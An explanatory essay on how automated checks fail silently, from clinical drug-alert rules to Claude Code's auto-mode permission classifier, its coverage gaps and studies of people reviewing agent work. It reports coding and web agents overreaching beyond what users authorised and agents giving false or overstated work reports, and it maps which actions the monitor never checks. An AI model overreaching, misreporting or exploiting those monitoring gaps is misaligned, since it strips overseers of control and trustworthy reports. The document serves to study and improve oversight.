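*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving a drug's route, which is the way it enters the body. The same ingredient can have very different effects as a tablet and as an eye drop, but many decision support rules identify drugs by ingredient alone.

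One organisation's software suggested treatment to help smokers quit, unless the patient was already receiving some. Its list of such treatments included varenicline, which at first came only as a tablet. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software automatically added it to the list. The software then stopped suggesting treatment for smokers who used the spray for their eyes. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondering whether it had been added to the list.

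Several organisations had software that suggested beta-blockers for heart patients who were not taking one. It made no suggestion for patients who used timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops for glaucoma. At another organisation, the software warned about duplicate drugs only if both were taken by the same route. That makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and tablet, but it also hid the warning when a patient was on both an injected and an oral anticoagulant, the kind of overlap that the Leuven pharmacists treated as a high risk of major bleeding.

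Four of the other faults produced false warnings, and hospitals found three of those four through the comments users typed when overriding the warnings. Doctors got reminders to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, a transplant drug, in patients who only used it in their eyes, and they wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

The timolol and cyclosporine faults both came from listing drugs without regard to route of administration. When a list triggers warnings, making it too broad produces false warnings that users complain about, but when a list cancels warnings, making it too broad hides warnings that users need, and they see nothing to complain about. Exceptions therefore need closer review than triggers. The same would apply to a filter on an agent's actions that skips everything in an approved folder, since it would also skip any new file placed there.

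### Signals that a rule has failed

Doctors notice false warnings quickly because they can check each warning against what they know about the patient. To notice a missing warning, a doctor has to remember that the rule exists, work out that the patient meets its conditions and see that nothing has appeared. A doctor who gets that far has already thought of the thyroid test and can order it, so the doctors who most need the reminder are the least likely to notice that it has stopped appearing.

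False warnings waste users' time, so users have a reason to report them. A hospital that adjusts its software mainly in response to complaints will tend to remove false warnings and seldom restore missing ones. Override records don't reveal missing warnings either, because nobody can override a warning that never appeared. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty warnings, but they started from the problem of overriding, which suits finding warnings that appear too often.

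*Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) compared the warnings displayed for each patient at Heidelberg University Hospital from one 24-hour period to the next, a method that can't detect a warning that was never displayed. The hospital lists warnings in a separate window, and the software doesn't record whether a doctor has read them. The paper called a warning "persistent" if it stayed until the patient left or the prescription ended, and "absent" if it disappeared while the prescription continued, for instance because a doctor had lowered the dose. Of 11,428 warnings, 56.1% became absent, ranging from 39.9% of those about unsuitable drugs for older people to 80.9% of those about drug interactions.

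The share of warnings marked "absent" is a rough measure of how often doctors followed them. It is probably too high, because doctors also change prescriptions for other reasons. The method can't detect a warning that never appeared, because it only looks for warnings seen in an earlier period. If a rule broke during a patient's stay, its warnings would disappear and the method would count them as absent, as if doctors had acted on them. A sudden jump in the percentage of absent warnings for one type would still be a useful clue that a rule had broken.

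Counting how often each rule produces a warning is more direct. A daily plot of these counts would have exposed the lead fault within weeks if anyone had been watching. The amiodarone fault would have been harder to see because the count fell so gradually. Comparing the number of reminders with a separate count of the patients who should get one works better for slow failures. That separate count has to identify amiodarone by something other than the code in the rule, or it will contain the same error.

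The fault was finally discovered using test patients for whom the right answer was known. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones after every related change and every major upgrade. These tests need fresh data, because a test patient whose amiodarone prescription dated from before November 2009 would have kept the old code and still produced the reminder. The test would have passed even though new patients got no reminder.

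When an AI agent's overseer sees an empty list of warnings, the checking program may have found nothing wrong, or it may never have run. A line such as "200 actions checked, none flagged" would rule out a crash, but not the amiodarone fault, in which the rule ran normally but searched for the wrong code. To detect that kind of fault, the team has to give the program a newly made harmful action in a test environment and see whether the warning appears.

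## Replacing approval prompts with an automated check

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user for permission before most commands. The user was often the only check on those commands, in the same position as a doctor facing a pop-up. Auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026 and has since made the default, gives most of these decisions to a second language model, the classifier, which reads each proposed command and allows or blocks it. Users make far fewer decisions, and a program reviews commands that many users had probably been approving with little thought.

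### What people do with approval prompts

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. As with overridden drug warnings, the rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands.

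Anthropic contrasts this rate with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for a whole task. Users reject 39% of plans, so they push back on some requests. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. An allow rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

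These rules may not reflect what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

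Being careful about code doesn't seem to make people careful about approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, but it gives little reason to hope that warning people about the danger will make them read the prompts.

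Some users may be watching the agent and interrupting it instead of approving its actions. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber describes an Anthropic usage study in which new users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. To interrupt, users have to notice a problem in the display, which is why the missing file names mattered so much to developers like btown.

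### From proposed action to verdict

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Unlike the tiers of drug warnings, they determine whether the classifier checks an action at all.

- Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, along with actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
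- Tier 2 covers creating and editing files inside the project folder. Claude Code allows these without consulting the classifier.
- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent delegates to other agents. These go to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier receives the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.

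Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| Stages used | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Of every 10,000 ordinary actions, the reasoning stage releases about 810 that the quick answer would have blocked, but it more than doubles the miss rate, to 17%. That rate is based on about nine misses in a sample of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

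In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Even though the classifier blocks so few ordinary actions, most of its blocks could be false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 overreaches. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten overreaching ones and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. A person who had to answer each block would soon be in the position of Axelsson's security officer. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and needs no human attention.

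Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, ordinary work would produce 20 blocks only after about 5,000 actions, so reaching the 20-block limit usually means something unusual is happening. But only blocks count towards these limits, so the user isn't alerted if the classifier wrongly allows every harmful action.

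If nobody was there to answer, Claude Code originally ended the run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, it now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent carry on. Claude Code also refuses the action if the classifier fails to return a verdict, so a crashed classifier doesn't look like a run with no problems, unlike the broken reminders in Boston, which made it look as if patients needed no test.

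### What the classifier never checks

Auto mode still leaves gaps in coverage, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards to fill them.

| Action that skips the classifier | Intended safeguard |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | A prompt the first time the agent's file tools read outside the working folders |
| Creating or editing ordinary project files | Version control and later review of the changes |
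| Anything that a narrow allow rule covers | The user's earlier decision to write the rule |
| Using the standard delete commands on a critical folder, such as the user's home folder | A prompt in the terminal, which turns into a refusal after two minutes without an answer |
| Using certain external tools that always require consent | A direct prompt to the user |
| Individual tool calls inside a program written in Code Mode | One classifier check of the whole program before it runs |

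Some files inside the project are exceptions. For example, changes to the version-control records or to Claude Code's own settings normally go to the classifier.

The safeguard for reading files is limited. Espeed, the user who caught Claude Code reading an SSH key, would now get a prompt if that was the agent's first read outside the project. If the user chooses to keep allowing such reads, later ones run without a prompt or a classifier check. The classifier would then run only if the agent tried to do something with the key, such as send it elsewhere. Users who want more protection can block all reads outside the working folders.

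The safeguard for edits depends on someone reading the changes. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 56% of developers said they inspected the changed lines, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Version control also can't restore a file it wasn't tracking.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Measuring the Permission Gate* by giving Claude Code 128 system-maintenance tasks that deliberately left the limits of the job unclear. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were project edits that were never sent to the classifier. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files directly, with the same effect.

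Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 70% of those it checked, so checking the edits as well would not have solved most of the problem. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

### Filtering what the checker reads

The classifier also receives only part of the action log. Claude Code sends it the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple look-ups, but leaves out the agent's own prose and the outputs of its tools.

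Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge the agent's actions without seeing its justification, because the agent's prose might contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already agreed. Tool outputs include web pages and files written by strangers, which may contain text meant to mislead the model reading them.

Removing the agent's messages and the tool outputs also made the classifier better at judging the overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to follow and that the agent's framing then has less influence on the verdict. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the users' messages.

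In the TangleTown order, the user had the agent's claim about the cart but not the evidence. The classifier sees the command without the agent's account of it. This makes the classifier harder to mislead but can also leave it without enough information.

Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer. The agent looks up the running jobs and cancels job abc123. The classifier receives the command containing that ID, but the filter has removed the list it came from. The classifier therefore can't determine whether the job is the user's or a colleague's, or whether the agent made the ID up. A summary can cause a similar problem by dropping a note that nobody has verified a claim.

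In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that such missing information causes. On the same 128 tasks, Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They then replayed actions from three coding agents through the same checking procedure, using nine models in ten settings. They varied what the checker could read and whether the user's request stated its limits, such as restricting the agent to the user's own files.

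| Information available to the checker | Missed with the original request | Missed with explicit limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request and actions | 58% | 9% |
| Tool outputs as well | 62% | 2% |
| Tool outputs and current details of each target | 59% | 1% |

Tool outputs didn't help when the request was vague. An output may show that a job belongs to a colleague, but acting on that job is out of scope only if the user has limited the agent to their own jobs. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that neither the request nor the outputs had stated. Once the request stated the limits, the outputs became valuable, especially for cancelling jobs by number, where they cut the miss rate from 60% to 4%.

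This may partly explain why Anthropic's classifier did no better with tool outputs, since real requests are often vague. The result doesn't show that Anthropic should put the outputs back, because Yang and colleagues didn't test any that contained hostile text. They also took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so their requests were more complete than most users' would be.

Still, on Claude Code's own classifier, stating the limits cut misses from 67% to 8% and wrongly blocked actions from 42% to 2%. When the three agents redid the whole tasks with the limits in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Taking a minute to say what the agent may touch could therefore be more useful than reviewing a long series of approvals.

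Anthropic has since returned some information to the classifier in a safer form. Claude Code checks for unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. The classifier gets these facts from a program, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

The same build command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. A checker that sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart. Caper, the system that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shall We Approve?*, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the checker a short report of what changed.

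The researchers tested Caper on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, but the command did hidden damage in one task and was harmless in the other. Without Caper's report, the checker wrongly blocked the harmless command in 61.8% of the pairs. With the report, it did so in 1.0% of the pairs, and it blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands. On a separate set of tasks, the reports were 99.4% smaller than the full records of what the commands had done. A shorter input can therefore support a better check if it keeps the evidence relevant to the decision. Caper can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a message already sent, so it has to cut the network connection during the trial run.

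### One dangerous command in each session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

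| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic reports that 800 commands were stopped only by auto mode and 6 only by the testers, and the other counts follow by subtraction. If each command had needed approval from both, 937 + 6 = 943 commands would have been stopped, or 89.6%, so adding a person who reads every prompt to auto mode would have raised detection by 0.6 percentage points.

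The gain is so small partly because the testers did worse on the commands auto mode missed. They stopped 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Both may have missed some commands because those commands looked harmless. A second check adds most when it relies on different evidence from the first, as when the pharmacists in Leuven compared prescription dates.

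Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The study probably understates how carefully people check commands in their own work, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no data of their own to lose. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the result can't distinguish people who always check from people who happened to notice once.

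The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is informative only when combined with the low false-alarm rate in the earlier test. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands may have resembled the dangers it had designed the classifier to catch.

People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They made only 18 decisions each, read descriptions in plain language and had no other work to do. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond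 the task, so a suspicious reader was often right, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of safe ones.

Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would make people more careful. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions and passed to the participant the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so reducing the number of prompts brought no improvement.

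A third group wrote standing rules in advance, for example about spending money or deleting things, and blocked fewer overreaching actions than either of the other groups. For 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask each time. When it asked, they usually said yes. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode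 leads to harm overall. Outside firms have also tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier after one of these tests.

### When a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes, and that switching to it could be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also advised using auto mode in isolated environments.

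The company gives this advice even though it found that people stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. An engineer who reviews a few changes to a live database is in a different position from a tester on their fiftieth prompt. A user can keep such reviews rare by writing rules that make Claude Code ask before particular commands, such as those that publish a new version, and leaving the rest to the classifier. The study didn't test this arrangement, so how much better people would do is unknown.

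When auto mode launched, Simon Willison objected that a safeguard built on a language model is non-deterministic, so it may give different verdicts on the same action (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). He preferred the fixed rules of a sandbox. When Anthropic published the tester study, he agreed that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). He also pointed out that auto mode had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

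Resilient Cyber argues for using fixed limits and a classifier together, and Claude Code allows this. If a user tells the agent in conversation not to upload any code, the classifier treats that as a reason to block uploads. But in a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and remove that message, leaving the classifier with no record of the limit. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code stores in its settings and applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

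## Three studies of people checking an agent's work

Many people would rather give an agent a task, do something else and judge the result when they come back than approve each command before it runs. They then depend on what the display shows of a run they didn't watch. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who recorded the TangleTown order, tested five such displays in three studies. Each study had twelve participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

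### Reading the full trace

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once, so they had to leave each run and return to it. The agent had to order the pizza, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
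|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna appetisers | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures measure the combined results of the person and the agent. They leave out errors that participants noticed and fixed, and include some that participants noticed but couldn't fix, so they don't measure how often participants missed errors. The researchers also scored generously. They accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, and accepted four recipe lists that differed from the expected answer.

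The aquarium task shows how an error can survive a full trace. The family had two adults, a child of five and a child of two, and planned four visits in a year:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one and carried on. If only the older child needs a youth ticket, an estimate that is $5 too low makes the saving $20 too low. The final figure looks as exact as one based on real prices. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

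The agent also had to make choices that the question didn't settle. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

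People can miss an agent's actions even when they watch the whole run. In the user study reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), the screen showed an agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

Participants in the Magentic-UI study found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One participant noticed that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it" and didn't check them.

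### Process and outcome summaries

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

- The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Clicking a box brought up a screenshot.
- The citation summary was a short written explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
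- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and marked which ones the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions. For a question about Friday train fares, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains.

The flowchart therefore described the agent's process, the specification described the outcome, and the citation summary mixed the two.

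| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The ranking is uncertain because each design was tested on its own three tasks, and the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to spot. The scoring also varied by task. Participants could answer that they had too little information, and this counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. There were also few judgments. Even if they were all independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification.

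Participants' written explanations are better evidence that a process summary can mislead. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they might have done much the same.

But an agent can follow a sensible plan and carry out one of its steps badly. In most of the failed recipe searches, for example, the agent went to the right site but never scrolled down to the appetiser section. A flowchart with a box for "search the recipe site" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled. A flowchart can expose a missing step, as when one participant realised that the agent had never checked whether the people recommending something had children, but it is much less useful for finding a step done badly.

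In this invented example, half of an agent's answers are wrong. The process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with correct answers and 80% of the runs with wrong ones. A user who sees a reasonable-looking process should lower the estimated chance of a wrong answer only slightly, from 50% to about 46%, because 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.475) = 0.457. A user who takes the process as strong evidence will accept many wrong answers.

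An agent's own report may make its work look more orderly than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, action logs and final reports of coding agents in thousands of real sessions. Reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work, but they moved in that direction as the work departed further from the plan. The comparison is coarse, since it sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing, but it suggests that users should be careful about treating a match between plan and report as a sign that the agent kept to the plan.

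The mere presence of evidence could also create false confidence. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see supporting material, and several didn't open all the screenshots attached to a claim.

Participants took longest with the specification, partly because it separated the facts from the order of events. They had trouble piecing the requirements into an account of the run, and one said the context was "very torn apart". They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This extra reading may be one reason they found more errors with the specification. If so, they might find fewer with a version that required less of it.

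On average, participants liked the specification best and the full Magentic-UI display least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would help most with checking, those eight ranked the full display first. People may therefore prefer a display that they think is worse for finding errors.

### The combined interface

The final study put the specification, the screenshots and the full trace on one screen. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a version of the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which removed the main weakness of the previous comparison. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

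| Measure | Ordinary trace | Combined interface | Effect size, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when participants missed a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. The averages for confidence differ by 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.35, which gives 0.88 before the correction and 0.85 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

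Accuracy rose by two judgments, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. The chance of catching a problem that is on the display, d in the earlier formula, therefore stayed at about 0.54.

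Among participants who missed an error, average confidence in the mistaken judgment rose from slightly below "moderately confident" (4 on the study's scale) to nearly "quite confident" (5). A more confident user has less reason to open the log or ask a colleague.

Twelve people are too few to settle most of these questions. The interval for accuracy includes a moderate loss as well as a large gain, so the study can't establish that the interface made no difference. A study would need about 140 judgments of wrong answers with each display, nearly six times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share of wrong answers caught. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and that result rests on 11 missed errors with each display and is one of several comparisons the researchers made. It is best treated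 as a warning to test in a larger study.

Small studies can show that a type of mistake happens and how people explain it. The evidence here is clearer on both points than on how the designs rank.

### How a false claim earned a green check mark

Each requirement in the combined interface had a green check mark to show that the agent had met it, a yellow question mark to show that this was unknown, or a red cross to show that the evidence contradicted it. The researchers assigned these marks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. Most readers would assume that someone had compared the requirement with the evidence. The researchers had followed the same rule for the specification in the second study.

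Under this rule, the false claim that the TangleTown cart held three items would have received a green mark. The mark would have repeated the agent's claim more prominently and made it look already checked.

The yellow and red marks help somewhat by drawing attention to failures that appear in the agent's account. Users need the most help with failures that the account gets wrong, but those are marked green. One participant said of the system that, with the check mark, "it just seems like it's 100% confident." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that wrongly placed marks contributed to the rise in confidence, but the study can't confirm this because the interface also changed many other things.

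False accounts are common enough to matter. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave developers about their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

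In one of these cases, an agent's changes passed 225 tests, and the agent uploaded them and reported "Done". But it had sent them to the wrong place, so the proposed change the user wanted to update was not updated. A display that ticked "change delivered" on the agent's word would have been wrong, even though a tick for "tests passed" would have been right.

The remedy is to base the mark on something other than the agent's statement. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the earlier conversation and the records of the agent's tool use. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had judged false or unsupported, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model found 60% when given only a general request to look for such claims. The detector still missed about one bad claim in eight, so a display shouldn't present its verdict as proof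 either. The display could use one symbol for "the agent reports this" and another for "a program compared this with the record", and leave the second blank until the comparison is done.

A mark from a real check can still mislead a reader about how much the check covers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests. Although the instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

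In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond running the required tests, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

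Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing how their first three solutions had turned out and 51% afterward, though their confidence hardly changed. An interface could give some of the same help by listing the requirements the tests had not covered next to the green mark.

### Showing what the agent did not do

A filter that only selects entries from the action log can't show that the agent never opened the official website or never scrolled down to the appetisers. The display has to compare the log with a list of what the task required to reveal such gaps. This is the main advantage of writing the requirements before the run, because the list then doesn't depend on the path the agent took.

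For the aquarium task, such a display might contain two short lines: "Youth price not found; the total uses an estimate" and "Assumes the family lives outside Washington". The user would then know to look up the youth price, and could immediately confirm whether the family lives outside Washington, which the agent can't do.

Listing assumptions can also expose choices that the agent made for convenience. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which displays them all on one page. The aquarium's site requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A user might not notice either assumption alone, but one who saw both would realise that the agent was taking whichever price was easiest to reach.

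Participants in the second study valued this kind of information. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", and thought the other summaries gave an impression of unjustified confidence. The final interface therefore separated requirements that the evidence contradicted from those the agent had found too little information about. A contradiction suggests that the answer is wrong, while missing information suggests that the agent should search again.

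Sources that the agent didn't try are harder to display, because the list would be endless. Several participants wondered whether Magentic-UI had ignored better ones. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest summarising dead ends and running a task along several paths to compare the answers. A display could also list a few obvious sources, such as the official website, and show whether the agent opened each one.

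A list of assumptions can be incomplete. Two participants worried when the interface listed few assumptions or none, because they suspected it had left some out. If the agent writes the list, it will probably omit any assumption it didn't recognise as one, so a short list isn't good evidence that the agent assumed little.

A simpler signal is the number of web pages that support an agent's answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a web agent that was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a Philadelphia museum and answered from "domain knowledge" instead of a page it had visited. The paper's system, also called HANSEL, displays the supporting pages for each answer. It would have none to display for this one, so the user could see from the empty panel that the answer still needs checking.

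### Evidence without a verdict

A short display can show the original pages instead of a summary in the agent's words. HANSEL picks out the few pages that matter and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. Zhang and colleagues analysed 96 runs and found that an average run had about 12 steps, only three of which were needed to verify the answer. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary, so it left out about one in seven.

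Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with HANSEL and half with a display of the agent's answer and links to its sources. The full trace was available with both. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1% overall, and from 60.7% to 67.9% when the agent had been wrong, but the overall difference could be due to chance. As in the last Magentic-UI study, the new display saved time and raised confidence without clearly helping people catch more errors.

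Some studies of assisted rating, in which people judge answers with help from an AI system, have found gains in accuracy, but these can come mainly from cases where the AI was already right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people difficult questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two likeliest answers with brief explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The gain on questions the model got wrong matters more for oversight, because a reviewer is there to catch the model's mistakes.

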